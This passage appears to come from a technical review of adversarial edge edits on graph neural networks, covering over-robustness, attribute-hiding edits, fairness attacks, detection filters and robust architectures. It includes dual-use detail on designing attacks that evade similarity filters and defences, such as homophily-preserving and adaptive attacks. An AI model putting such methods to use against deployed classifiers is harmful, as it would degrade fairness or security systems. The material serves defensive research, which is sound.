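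For real graphs, nobody knows the best possible classifier. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs from known probabilities, with 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes have an edge with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% otherwise, which roughly matches a node's neighbourhood in Cora. With equal class sizes, each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by about 4.2, and each neighbour in B divides them by the same factor. Three neighbours in A and one in B give odds of about 18 to 1 for A. Adding two edges to nodes in B makes the odds even, and adding a third makes them about 4.2 to 1 for B.

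A node's features also provide evidence about its class. Their strength K is the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations. On average, features provide as much evidence as about a third of a neighbour when K = 1, about three neighbours when K = 3, and about nine when K = 5. The table shows the share of nodes whose best possible prediction changes when an attacker uses the whole budget on cross-class edges.

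| Edges added per node | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| The node's degree + 2 | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Gosch and colleagues found that all the graph neural networks they tested were over-robust when edges mattered, meaning that they kept their predictions after edits had changed the best answer. They counted how many edits each model withstood relative to a node's degree, then calculated the share of that robustness beyond the point where the best answer changed. For a GCN with K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack that joins the target to other-class nodes with similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which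 spreads known labels along edges, lowered the share under the weak attack to 20.9%.

A similar pattern appeared on Cora-ML, a version of Cora, where the median degree-1 node withstood more than ten edits from a weak attack. Gosch and colleagues can only conjecture that part of this resistance is over-robustness, because they have no reference classifier for Cora-ML.

Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on the attribute. If the label is a community defined by its edges, enough edits move a node to another community. But a spammer who befriends genuine users is still a spammer, and the operator wants the model to keep labeling them as one. The reference classifier then reflects only the edited edges, which an operator who expects manipulation has good reason to distrust. An attacker trying to hide an attribute succeeds when the odds become even.

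These results make large per-node budgets hard to interpret. Bojchevski and Günnemann's limit of d + 3 flips is looser than the last row of the table, so many of their successful attacks on Cora may have left the target with edges that actually favoured another class. A global budget does not solve this, because an attacker can still concentrate the flips on a few nodes.

A tester should report results for one edge flip, two flips, and a number of flips equal to about half the node's degree before moving to larger budgets. At those larger budgets, a simple vote among labelled neighbours roughly shows whether the edges still support the original answer. Strong attacks are also better for comparing models. In Gosch and colleagues' synthetic tests, they produced the same ranking of models whether or not the measure accounted for changes in the right answer, while weak attacks could produce a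 very different ranking.

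## Using the same edits to protect a sensitive attribute

An operator can use the edits from the earlier sections to protect users. If a job site recommends contacts from embeddings that encode gender or ethnicity, its recommendations may depend on those attributes, and anyone who obtains the embeddings can infer a user's gender or ethnicity. The operator can reduce both risks by editing edges so that a user's neighbours reveal less about the user's group, but the embeddings also need to remain useful.

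Studies of protection report two scores, one for a probe that predicts the sensitive attribute and one for the main task, usually link prediction. Attack studies seldom measure the two separately. In VIKING's classification tests, the main task was to predict the same label the attack was meant to hide, so a lower score could mean either that the attack had removed information about the label or that it had damaged the embedding in general.

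### Dropping edges within groups

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, remove edges at random during training, with a bias towards edges that join members of the same group:

1. Build a mask with a 1 for each pair of nodes in different groups and a 0 for each pair in the same group.
2. Flip each entry of the mask with probability 1/2 − δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1/2.
3. Keep only the edges whose mask entry is now 1.
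4. Train for one epoch, or generate one batch of random walks, on the remaining edges. Then go back to the full graph and draw a new mask.

This drops half of all edges regardless of group at δ = 0, and every same-group edge but no cross-group edges at δ = 1/2. Spinelli and colleagues mostly use δ = 0.25, which keeps three quarters of the cross-group edges and one quarter of the same-group edges. On Cora, with paper class as the attribute, each copy would lose about 65% of its edges, and edge homophily would fall from 0.81 to about 0.59. No attacker in this literature is allowed to edit that many edges, but an operator doesn't need to conceal the edits, and different edges survive in each copy.

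The next table shows how well three probes could predict a researcher's continent from embeddings of DBLP, a co-author network. FairWalk is a version of node2vec whose walks are equally likely to step to each group among a node's neighbours. DeBayes supplies the attribute to the model separately during training, to reduce how much of it the vectors encode. The scores are accuracies averaged over five continents, so guessing gives 20%.

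| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Link prediction, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairWalk | 53.5 | 20.8 | 74.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBayes | 20.0 | 20.9 | 63.9 | 91.2 |
| node2vec with FairDrop | 31.6 | 20.0 | 34.4 | 88.1 |

A tester who used only the logistic regression would conclude that DeBayes had removed the attribute completely, yet a neural network predicts it correctly for most researchers. FairDrop gives the best protection against the neural network, but its link accuracy is about five points lower than FairWalk's. The printed formula for the probe score weights groups by size, which would give ordinary accuracy, but a score of exactly 20.0 with five groups indicates an unweighted average.

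On a Facebook network, FairDrop lowered the neural probe's score for gender to 49.9%, no better than guessing. But a probe given the vectors of two linked users together scored 99.0%. Memorisation may explain part of the higher score. The average user has 44 links, so if the test held out edges instead of users, the probe was trained on most users' vectors and genders many times. Holding out whole users would show whether memorisation contributed.

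Protection was much weaker on Cora, where the neural probe still identified a paper's class 58.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. FairDrop also barely improved the fairness of a GCN that predicts links on Cora. The model's rate of predicted links was 53.5 points higher within classes than across them, and FairDrop lowered this gap only to 52.9.

FairDrop chooses among same-group edges at random. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) instead scores them without retraining and, like VIKING, favours edges at low-degree nodes.

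### Repairing the adjacency matrix

Removing edges cannot give a user any contacts in another group. Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, add edges as well. Optimal transport is a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another. Here each point is a row of the adjacency matrix, which lists one node's neighbours. With two groups, the repair has four steps:

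1. Split the rows into A₀, for the N₀ nodes of one group, and A₁, for the N₁ nodes of the other.
2. Compute the squared distance between each row of A₀ and each row of A₁. For rows of 0s and 1s, this is the number of neighbours that only one of the two nodes has.
3. Find the transport plan γ, a table of weights that matches nodes across the groups at the lowest total distance. Each row of γ sums to 1/N₀ and each column to 1/N₁.
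4. Replace each row of the adjacency matrix with a weighted average of itself and its matches:

Ã₀ = π₀A₀ + π₁N₀γA₁ and Ã₁ = π₁A₁ + π₀N₁γᵀA₀,

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the nodes. The printed formula omits the factors N₀ and N₁, without which the matched rows would contribute almost nothing in a large graph.

In the bridged triangles, one of the plans with the smallest total distance matches a1 with b3, a2 with b2, and a3 with b1, for a total of 10. Any plan that matches a3 with b3 has a total of 14. After averaging, a1 and b3 have the same row, with a weight of 1 for a3 and 1/2 for a2, b1 and b2. Those are the neighbours that a1 and b3 share in the octahedron, and the other two pairs also get their octahedron neighbours. The repair therefore produces the mix of neighbours that hides the label without computing a homophily score. The new matrix contains fractions and need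 not be symmetric. Here, a1's row has a weight of 1 for a3, while a3's row has a weight of 1/2 for a1. An embedding method has to accept such weights, or the operator has to convert them first.

An optional penalty with strength λ keeps nodes with similar neighbours similar after the repair. On PolBlogs, the repair lowered adjusted homophily from 0.81 to 0.14 without the penalty, but only to 0.68 with λ = 1. An attacker who added ordinary links between the two political sides would need about 60% more edges to reach 0.14.

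Laclau and colleagues measured results by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each cell shows the AUC of a logistic regression probe for the attribute, followed by the AUC for link prediction.

| Network and attribute | node2vec | FairWalk | Repair | Repair, λ = 1 | Random cross-group edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
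| PolBlogs, political side | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| Facebook, gender | 0.64 / 0.98 | 0.61 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.96 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
| DBLP, continent | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.54 |

The last column shows why an attack study needs both scores. Random cross-group edges hide a blog's political side best according to the probe, but they reduce link prediction to nearly chance. On DBLP, the repair hides the continent about as well as random edges do and keeps far more of the information about links, though it still lowers link AUC by 20 points. The choice of edges can therefore make removing an attribute more selective.

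FairWalk's probe scores are within 0.03 of plain node2vec's in all three rows, so FairWalk can roughly stand in for the unprotected embedding that Spinelli and colleagues left out of their comparison.

Some loss on the main task may be unavoidable. According to *FairProp* (2026), another method, FairSAD, is based on the argument that deleting information about a sensitive attribute also deletes task information correlated with it. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) generates a new graph instead of editing the old one, aiming to make the new graph's edges independent of the attribute.

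### Edits for individual users

Hsieh and Li (2021), in *NetFense*, choose flips around one user at a time. They train two simplified GCNs on the clean graph, one for a private label with two values and one for the label that should remain predictable. At each step, they make the flip that gives the lowest value of

(difference between the two private-class scores)² / (score of the user's main class).

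A small numerator means the model cannot identify the correct private value, and a large denominator means it still predicts the main class correctly. The table shows accuracy on the targeted nodes, in percent.

| Edits | Cora, private | Cora, main | CiteSeer, private | CiteSeer, main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 |
| Random | 60.5 | 85.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Nettack | 2.0 | 69.0 | 27.0 | 24.5 |
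| NetFense | 54.0 | 91.5 | 68.5 | 84.5 |

Nettack's edits to Cora leave predictions of the sensitive attribute only 2% accurate, which does not protect it. An observer who knows about the edits can reverse every prediction and be right 98% of the time, just as a complete bipartite graph reveals both classes. When the attribute has two values, protection should therefore aim for 50% accuracy. NetFense comes close to that on Cora but not on CiteSeer.

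These experiments allowed up to 20 edge flips per target, a generous budget given that the average paper in this version of Cora has four links. The datasets also contain no private labels, so Hsieh and Li used one of the node features as a substitute.

A platform cannot make users befriend or drop anyone, but Hsieh and Li suggest that it could warn them when a new connection would reveal a private attribute, or offer to hide such connections automatically. Users probably need this help. In *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023) asked participants which three of eight network edits would best hide a missing link. Their choices did about as well as random ones and worse than an algorithm's. The result may not carry over exactly to attributes such as gender, because participants were hiding a link.

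### How the attribute comes back

Editing edges doesn't change what a user's profile reveals. Song and Palanisamy (2024) tested this in *MAPPING* on synthetic graphs with two sensitive attributes. They measured the distance correlation between a graph neural network's predictions and those attributes, which is 0 if the predictions are independent of the attributes.

| Cleaned part of the data | Distance correlation |
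|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% |
| Edges only | 26.8% |
| Features only | 17.0% |
| Edges and features | 12.6% |

Cleaning the edges alone made almost no difference, but it helped once the features were clean too. The features in this experiment were strongly correlated with the attributes, so edges could matter more elsewhere. In an older experiment on Facebook data, Heatherly and colleagues similarly found that removing friendship links and profile details together was the best way to lower a classifier's accuracy, according to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015).

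Even cleaning both may not stop a stronger attacker. In *Taipan* (2026), Song and Palanisamy train an inference model on another graph whose users' attributes the attacker knows, then adapt it to the protected graph. They tested it on graphs cleaned with their own earlier method, MAPPING, including two samples of the Slovak social network Pokec. The model got every sensitive attribute right for 51% of users in one sample and 48% in the other. In the first sample, cleaning had more than halved the distance correlation between simple embeddings and the attributes, from 33.1% to 14.5%. A large fall in correlation is therefore weak evidence of privacy. (The results table labels the MAPPING rows "FairGNN".)

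Song and Palanisamy also tested PrivDPR, which generates graphs under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output reveals about any one node. At PrivDPR's strictest setting, the attack model still recovered all attributes for 46% of users in the first Pokec sample. Differential privacy does not prevent an attacker from learning a general pattern, such as a tendency to befriend people of the same age, and applying it to individuals.

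FairDrop changes only the copies of the graph used in training, so it cannot protect users whose original edges are public. In *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026), a majority vote among neighbours inferred the chosen attribute on unprotected Cora with over 90% accuracy. *Adversarial Privacy Preserving Graph Embedding against Inference Attack* (2020) points out that hiding direct links between similar users is not enough either, because shared friends can reveal the attribute.

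Lower homophily does not guarantee fair link prediction. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested six fairness-aware methods on 256 generated graphs for each of three kinds of network. After they adjusted statistically for homophily, fairness still depended on other differences, such as whether one group had most of the well-connected nodes. None of the six methods was robust to these differences. They did not test FairDrop, but it probably has the same weakness because it acts only on homophily.

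### Cross-group links that make predictions less fair

An attacker can use links between groups to harm one of them. *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adds links between random nodes that differ in both group and class. Suppose a model predicts who earns a high salary, and the attacker links high earners in group 1 to low earners in group 0. Averaging over neighbours makes the high earners in group 1 look poorer and the low earners in group 0 look richer. The model then predicts high salaries more often for group 0.

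Hussain and colleagues measured the parity gap, the difference between groups in how often the model predicts the positive class. They used a Pokec sample with 617,765 edges, where the model predicted users' field of work and the groups were regions. Adding 10% more edges widened the gap to about 0.2. Creating a similar gap in favour of the other group took 20% more edges, because the clean model already favoured one group. With 15% more edges, an attacker who knew only 10% of the labelled nodes could still cause much of the increase in the gap.

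Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would miss the attack. PR-BCD, an ordinary attack, lowered accuracy considerably but had little effect on the parity gap, so testing a model against ordinary attacks gives little information about fairness. FairGNN and NIFTY, two models designed for fairness, did not stop the fairness attack, nor did randomly dropping edges that join different groups and classes.

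Hussain and colleagues warn of a "trap of inter-group links", because ordinary users can create the same pattern without an attacker. FairDrop favours cross-group edges without checking the class of either node, so it could strengthen this pattern in a graph that already has it. An operator who edits edges to protect a group should count the new or surviving cross-group links for each combination of classes, and measure the parity gap after retraining as well as the probe's score. Cross-group links within one class had no consistent effect on the gap in these tests, so they are the safer choice.

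## Finding and removing adversarial edges

Attacks on a homophilous graph mainly add edges between unlike nodes, so most defences against edge edits search for such edges and delete them, or reduce their weight, before or during training. This conflicts with protective methods such as FairDrop, which deliberately raise the share of edges between groups. An operator who adds cross-group edges to protect users and then cleans the graph will probably remove many of those edges.

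### What gives an added edge away

Degree and centrality do not reliably distinguish adversarial edges from ordinary ones. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that the 1,000 edges their spectral attack ranked highest on Cora involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, and Gupta and Chakraborty found much the same for VIKING. Gupta and Chakraborty also measured betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through an edge. The values for adversarial edges peaked at the same point as those for ordinary edges and were spread about as widely. The spectral attack's edges also overlapped with ordinary ones in centrality. A threshold on either measure would therefore miss most adversarial edges or delete many ordinary ones. Both studies looked at one statistic at a time, so a detector that combines several might do better.

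Label disagreement is more informative, at least for VIKING, whose best additions join nodes with different labels. Cora has about 1,500 genuine edges between classes. If an attacker adds 1,000 more, deleting every cross-class edge removes all the additions along with those 1,500. But the operator doesn't know most of the labels. With labels for a random 10% of the nodes, the operator would know both endpoints' labels for only about ten of the 1,000 additions.

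Features are often available for every node, which makes them a practical substitute. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) collects five measures for scoring suspect edges, most of which rely on the observations that attackers add edges more often than they remove them and tend to connect dissimilar nodes. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), the strongest edits found against each of several defended models were also mostly additions.

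### Deleting or down-weighting dissimilar edges

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, proposed the simplest filter. It computes the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes on each edge and deletes the edge if the similarity is very low. For features that are 0 or 1, such as whether a paper contains a word,

J = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁),

where M₁₁ counts the features that both nodes have, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count those that only one of them has. Two papers with 20 words each and four in common have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11.

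In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours. It removed the edge to a paper whose similarity to the target was 0.113 and added edges to two papers whose similarity was 0. The filter's threshold has to be low, because even the genuine neighbour that Nettack disconnected here shared few words with the target. Wu and colleagues report that the filter stopped targeted attacks without lowering a GCN's accuracy.

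Nodes that share words can still belong to different classes, however. When *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* adapted its attacks to the Jaccard filter, the attacks chose pairs of nodes with more similar features, but the two nodes belonged to different classes as often as in attacks on an undefended GCN.

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik proposed in 2020, works inside a graph neural network. When the network averages a node's neighbours, GNNGuard weights each neighbour by the cosine similarity between its vector and the node's, and leaves out neighbours whose weight is too low. According to Chen and colleagues, the published code needs resources that grow with the square of the number of nodes, so they wrote a faster version for their own tests.

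This kind of weighting can lower accuracy even on a homophilous graph. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan et al., 2026) found that GNNGuard's accuracy on unaltered Cora test nodes was 4.3 to 5.5 points below that of a plain GCN, depending on which attack had altered the training graph. On OGB-arxiv, a much larger citation network, GNNGuard lost essentially no accuracy.

### Low rank and learned graphs

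The SVD defence splits the adjacency matrix into components, keeps those with the largest singular values, and trains the model on the matrix rebuilt from them. It does not use node features. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library that includes both this defence and the Jaccard filter, explains that the defence drops the components with small singular values because Nettack mainly changes those values.

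In the bridged triangles, if the bridge is an attacker's edge and each node also has an edge to itself, as in a GCN, the singular values are 3.41, 2.73, 0.73, 0.59, 0 and 0. Keeping only the two largest gives the edges inside the triangles weights of 0.97 to 1.00 and the bridge a weight of 0.56. But it also gives weights to pairs of nodes that have no edge, such as 0.21 for a1 and b3 and −0.11 for a1 and b1. A genuine bridge between two communities would also lose almost half its weight, which may be one reason why *DefenseVGAE* (2020) found that the defence does not always perform well on clean data.

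Pro-GNN, the method in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, learns a new graph and trains the classifier on it at the same time. The new graph S has a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes. The method alternates between updating S and updating the classifier, to minimise the classifier's training loss plus a weighted sum of four terms:

- ‖A − S‖², which keeps the new graph close to the one the operator received;
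- the sum of all entries of S, which favours few edges;
- the sum of the singular values of S, which favours low rank;
- Σ Sᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² over pairs of nodes, which penalises edges between nodes with different features.

Metattack left traces in the graph. It raised the rank of the adjacency matrix and tended to connect nodes with very different features. Deleting the edges it added lowered the rank faster than deleting ordinary edges did.

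Training the classifier while cleaning the graph matters because a graph cleaned in advance may not suit the task. Wu and colleagues had already seen a hint that this could work, in a test on a single node chosen because the GCN classified it with very high confidence before the attack. After Nettack, the GCN misclassified the node with 99.8% confidence. When they let training adjust the edge weights, with no other change, the GCN classified it correctly with 91.2% confidence.

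Large graphs with communities tend to have low rank, but rank can mislead about individual edges. With self-edges, two separate triangles have rank 2, and joining them with a bridge raises the rank to 4. If one triangle lacks an edge, adding that edge lowers the rank from 4 to 2. Both results fit the theory. Neither holds without self-edges, where the bridge leaves the rank at 6 and completing the triangle raises it from 5 to 6.

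| Defence | What it does | Trace it relies on | Needs node features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filter | Deletes edges before training | Linked nodes share few features | Yes |
| SVD | Rebuilds the adjacency matrix before training | Changes in small singular values | No |
| Pro-GNN | Learns edge weights along with the classifier | More edges, higher rank, larger feature differences | Only for one term |
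| GNNGuard | Reweights neighbours inside the model | Low cosine similarity | Yes |

The Jaccard filter and GNNGuard cannot restore an edge that an attacker removed, but SVD and Pro-GNN can in principle, because they may give weight to two nodes that have no edge between them.

An operator who uses DeepWalk or node2vec can run the Jaccard filter or SVD first, then embed the result. After SVD, they have to set negative weights to 0, because a random walk cannot use them. GNNGuard does not apply to these methods because they have no layers that average over neighbours.

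### Graphs without node features

Gupta and Chakraborty designed VIKING for graphs without node features, where an operator has much less to compare. Giving every node its own one-hot feature vector is a common workaround, but it does not help. Any two different nodes then have a Jaccard similarity of 0, so the filter deletes every edge or none. Pro-GNN's feature term also becomes useless, because it equals the number of nodes for any set of edges that leaves no node isolated.

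That leaves the structure of the graph. Yang and colleagues keep Pro-GNN's penalties on the number of edges and on rank, make the feature term optional, and add

Σ ηₖ · ‖Ŝ − Âᵏ‖², summed over k = 1 to K.

Here Ŝ and Â are the normalised new and original graphs, and the ηₖ are weights. An entry of Âᵏ is large if many k-step walks connect the two nodes, so the term favours edges between nodes that other short routes also connect. In the bridged triangles, a1 and a2 are also connected through a3, but the bridge is the only short route between a3 and b3.

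This test has two weaknesses. In a sparse citation network, two papers can cite each other without sharing a neighbour, so genuine edges may lack support. An attacker can also create support by adding several edges between the same two groups. In the octahedron, where five added edges have mixed the triangles completely, all edges have equivalent positions, so no statistic computed from the structure alone can identify the five additions.

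The operator could also use predicted labels, but would have to predict them from an embedding of the edited graph. If the attack has worked, these predictions are wrong and the added edges seem to join nodes of the same class. An older copy of the graph would be more useful, because the operator could examine only the edges that have changed since.

### Attacks that keep homophily high

If defences check for a fall in homophily, an attacker can try to prevent one. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* does this by adding a second term to the attack loss. The attacker sets a limit ε on the relative fall in edge homophily. While the fall is well below the limit, the loss rewards only damage to the classifier. As the fall approaches the limit, the weight shifts to the second term, which rewards keeping homophily at its original level, so the attack adds same-class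 edges or removes cross-class ones.

The table shows edge homophily and the accuracy of a retrained GCN, with a stated budget of 5% of the edges.

| Limit ε | Cora, homophily | Cora, accuracy | CiteSeer, homophily | CiteSeer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.744 | 81.7% | 0.587 | 69.9% |
| No limit | 0.702 | 68.7% | 0.549 | 55.7% |
| 4% | 0.712 | 70.8% | 0.560 | 58.0% |
| 1% | 0.727 | 72.9% | 0.569 | 61.4% |

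Under the strictest limit, the attack still did 60% to 73% of the damage across three kinds of graph neural network and both datasets. On Cora, the limit reduced the fall in homophily from 0.042 to 0.017, which is still 2.3% of the clean value, probably because the attacker works with predicted labels while the table uses true ones. The reported homophily of 0.702 without the limit is slightly inconsistent with the attack's stated budget, because adding 5% more edges, all between classes, would lower Cora's homophily only to 0.709.

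Individual edits can be easy to spot even when overall homophily is stable. If the attack on Cora with a 1% limit only adds edges, about 60% of those edges must join different classes to produce a homophily of 0.727. A filter that checks each edge could catch many of them, even though a monitor that tracks only the overall ratio might miss the attack.

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to feature similarity, for attackers who add new nodes. These attackers choose their nodes' features, and ordinary optimisation makes those features less like the neighbours' features, so the edges are easy to filter out. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that adding nodes does at least as much harm as adding edges when the model has no defence, but no more harm than adding edges once the model deletes edges that join nodes less similar than any linked pair in the clean graph. Their *harmonious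 objective* therefore adds a reward, with weight λ, for the new nodes' average node-centric homophily.

The harmonious objective made similarity filters ineffective. On Cora, an injection attack called TDGIA lowered the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence from 85.7% to 83.4% without this objective and to 57.0% with it, which is below the 61.8% of a neural network that ignores edges.

The objective's drawback appears on models without a defence. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025) ran TDGIA with and without the objective, increasing the number of nodes in Cora by 5%. Their scores are probably fractions of clean accuracy, since values near 0.99 are far above the accuracy these models reach on Cora.

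| Attack on Cora | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.899 | 0.984 |
| TDGIA with harmonious objective | 0.929 | 0.909 |
| QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.818 |

The objective reduced the damage to undefended models by about 30% and increased the damage to defended ones almost sixfold. QUGIA, Liu and colleagues' own attack, largely avoids this trade-off, but it has to query the victim model repeatedly. It copies the target's features to the new node, changes only a fixed number of them, and connects the new node to the target and some of the target's neighbours. In *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems*, Liang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave each new node just one edge and still raised GNNGuard's error rate on a citation network from 29% to 73%, although the attack was much weaker on two dense shopping networks.

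An attacker who only flips edges cannot change node features, but can choose among millions of pairs of nodes. Against GNNGuard, the strongest edits in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* joined nodes with very similar features, and they included more deletions than the edits against most other models. VIKING can do something similar with a small change. A tester can discard every candidate addition whose feature similarity is below the filter's threshold, then rank the rest by θ as usual. This is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

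### When honest edges look suspicious

On a heterophilous graph, a similarity filter can delete the edges that reveal the label and keep the ones an attacker added. For example, a complete bipartite graph might join three class A nodes with features (1, 0) to three class B nodes with features (0, 1). Each of the nine edges has a similarity of 0, so the Jaccard filter deletes them all, although they separate the classes perfectly. If an attacker adds an edge between two class A nodes, its similarity is 1 and the filter keeps only that edge.

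A filter that removed every cross-class edge would severely damage some real graphs. In *roman-empire*, only 5% of edges join words with the same grammatical role, so the filter would delete 95% of the edges. Chen and colleagues' argument for pruning covers only graphs with fairly high homophily. Zhu and colleagues' theory implies that on dense heterophilous graphs, the harmful edges can be the same-class ones, which a similarity filter would keep.

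Low-rank methods do not have this weakness. The complete bipartite graph has only two non-zero singular values, both equal to 3, so the SVD defence with two components reproduces it exactly.

In a graph with label heterophily, linked nodes tend to have different labels but may still have similar features. An operator can check this on a trusted copy of the graph by comparing the feature similarity of linked pairs with that of random unlinked pairs. If the two distributions are about the same, feature similarity cannot identify added edges. If linked pairs are less similar, a filter that removes edges between dissimilar nodes will mostly delete genuine edges.

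Averages can also hide harm to particular users. On a homophilous social network, someone whose friends are mostly unlike them may lose nearly all their edges to a filter that hardly affects anyone else. A tester should therefore count the edges the filter deletes from the clean graph and the nodes it isolates, and check which groups those nodes belong to.

### From suspicious edges to suspicious nodes

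Pan and colleagues use feature similarity to look for altered nodes instead of altered edges. They study backdoor attacks, in which an attacker attaches a trigger to a few training nodes and gives those nodes a chosen label. The trigger can be a small group of extra nodes or a change to the node's features. A model trained on this data gives the chosen label to any node that carries the trigger and classifies other nodes normally.

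Their measure, *feature-based homophily*, is essentially Chen and colleagues' node-centric homophily. The table shows its average for untouched nodes and for poisoned training nodes under two attacks: GTA, which attaches extra nodes, and SPEAR, which changes only features.

| Dataset | GTA, clean | GTA, poisoned | SPEAR, clean | SPEAR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.176 | 0.121 |
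| Flickr | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.310 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.835 | 0.585 | 0.814 | 0.085 |

Poisoned nodes have a lower average in every case, but the gap under SPEAR ranges from very large on OGB-arxiv to almost zero on Flickr. Averages also do not show how much the two groups overlap. Pan and colleagues therefore train a model to reconstruct each node's features and the sum of its neighbours' features, instead of setting a threshold on the measure itself. By default, they flag the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. Training then gives suspicious labels less weight and discourages predictions of those labels.

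On OGB-arxiv, this defense flagged 86% to 100% of the poisoned nodes, depending on the attack. SPEAR's backdoor never worked against it, but succeeded 97.5% of the time against GNNGuard and 98.9% of the time against a method that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. SPEAR adds no edges, so deleting edges leaves its trigger in place.

However, at least 86% of the flagged nodes were false alarms. The method flagged 3% of the training graph's roughly 135,000 nodes, or about 4,060, but SPEAR poisoned only 565. Weighting nodes by their reconstruction error limits the harm. Without it, accuracy on clean nodes under SPEAR fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. The sign in the formula for suspiciousness is worth checking before reimplementing the method, because the score as printed falls as the reconstruction error rises, which contradicts the text.

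Node-level similarity is less suited to finding scattered edge flips. Suppose a node has ten neighbours of its own class, all with the same degree and one-hot class features. Adding one neighbour from another class lowers its node-centric homophily only from 1 to 0.995, while the similarity across the new edge is 0. For a node with two neighbours, the same addition lowers the measure to 0.894. Edge scores are therefore better for finding a few edits at well-connected accounts, while node scores can help find edits at low-degree accounts or places where many edits are concentrated.

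## Making models robust and testing the defence

Instead of removing suspicious edges, an operator can choose a model that depends less on any single neighbour. Showing that such a model works is difficult, because many defences looked strong until someone designed an attack against them.

### Keeping a node's own features separate

A GCN averages a node's features with its neighbours', so every added edge dilutes the node's own information. GraphSAGE averages only the neighbours' features and concatenates the result with the node's own vector, so the next layer can weight the two differently. APPNP first predicts a class from each node's own features, then repeatedly blends that prediction with the neighbours' predictions.

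Zhu and colleagues prove that this separation helps in the two-layer linear model they used for their theorems on homophily. They replace the ordinary average with

(1 − α) · (average over the neighbours) + α · (the node's own features).

At α = 1/(1 + d_u), where d_u is the helper node's degree, this equals the ordinary average. If α is larger and homophily is above 1/c, where c is the number of classes, a harmful flip increases the attacker's loss by less than it would with the ordinary average.

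Suppose a node has four neighbours, all in its own class, and an attacker adds one from another class. With one-hot features and one layer that averages the node with its neighbours, the lead of the node's own class over the other falls from 1 to 0.67. If the layer instead gives weight α to the node's own features and the rest to its neighbours' average, the lead falls only to 0.8 at α = 0.5. At α = 1 the lead doesn't fall, but the model ignores the edges.

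The table shows accuracy on target nodes before and after Nettack poisoned the graph. For each target, Nettack flipped as many edges as the target had neighbours. FB100 is the Facebook network and Snap is the patent network from the same study. H2GCN keeps the output of every layer alongside the node's own vector, and GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| Model | Own features separate | Cora | CiteSeer | FB100 | Snap |
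|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no | 82.78 to 18.33 | 72.78 to 20.56 | 56.11 to 0.00 | 30.56 to 2.22 |
| GPR-GNN | yes | 82.22 to 21.67 | 67.78 to 24.44 | 56.67 to 2.78 | 27.78 to 4.44 |
| GraphSAGE | yes | 82.22 to 36.67 | 70.56 to 31.67 | 60.00 to 33.89 | 24.44 to 16.67 |
| APPNP | yes | 72.22 to 58.33 | 68.33 to 56.11 | 58.89 to 36.67 | 28.33 to 25.00 |
| GCN with SVD | no | 75.56 to 53.33 | 59.44 to 28.89 | 50.56 to 41.67 | 27.78 to 25.00 |
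| GraphSAGE with SVD | yes | 77.22 to 71.67 | 70.00 to 67.78 | 60.00 to 60.00 | 27.22 to 26.67 |
| H2GCN with SVD | yes | 74.44 to 70.00 | 70.00 to 65.00 | 61.67 to 59.44 | 30.56 to 28.89 |
| Neural network without edges | – | 64.44 | 70.56 | 57.78 | 30.00 |

Separation alone gives uneven protection, and GPR-GNN gains almost nothing from it. Combining separation with the SVD defence works much better, but lowers clean accuracy on Cora by about five points. On CiteSeer and Snap, the neural network that doesn't use edges scored higher than every graph model under attack, although its lead over the best of them was within the noise.

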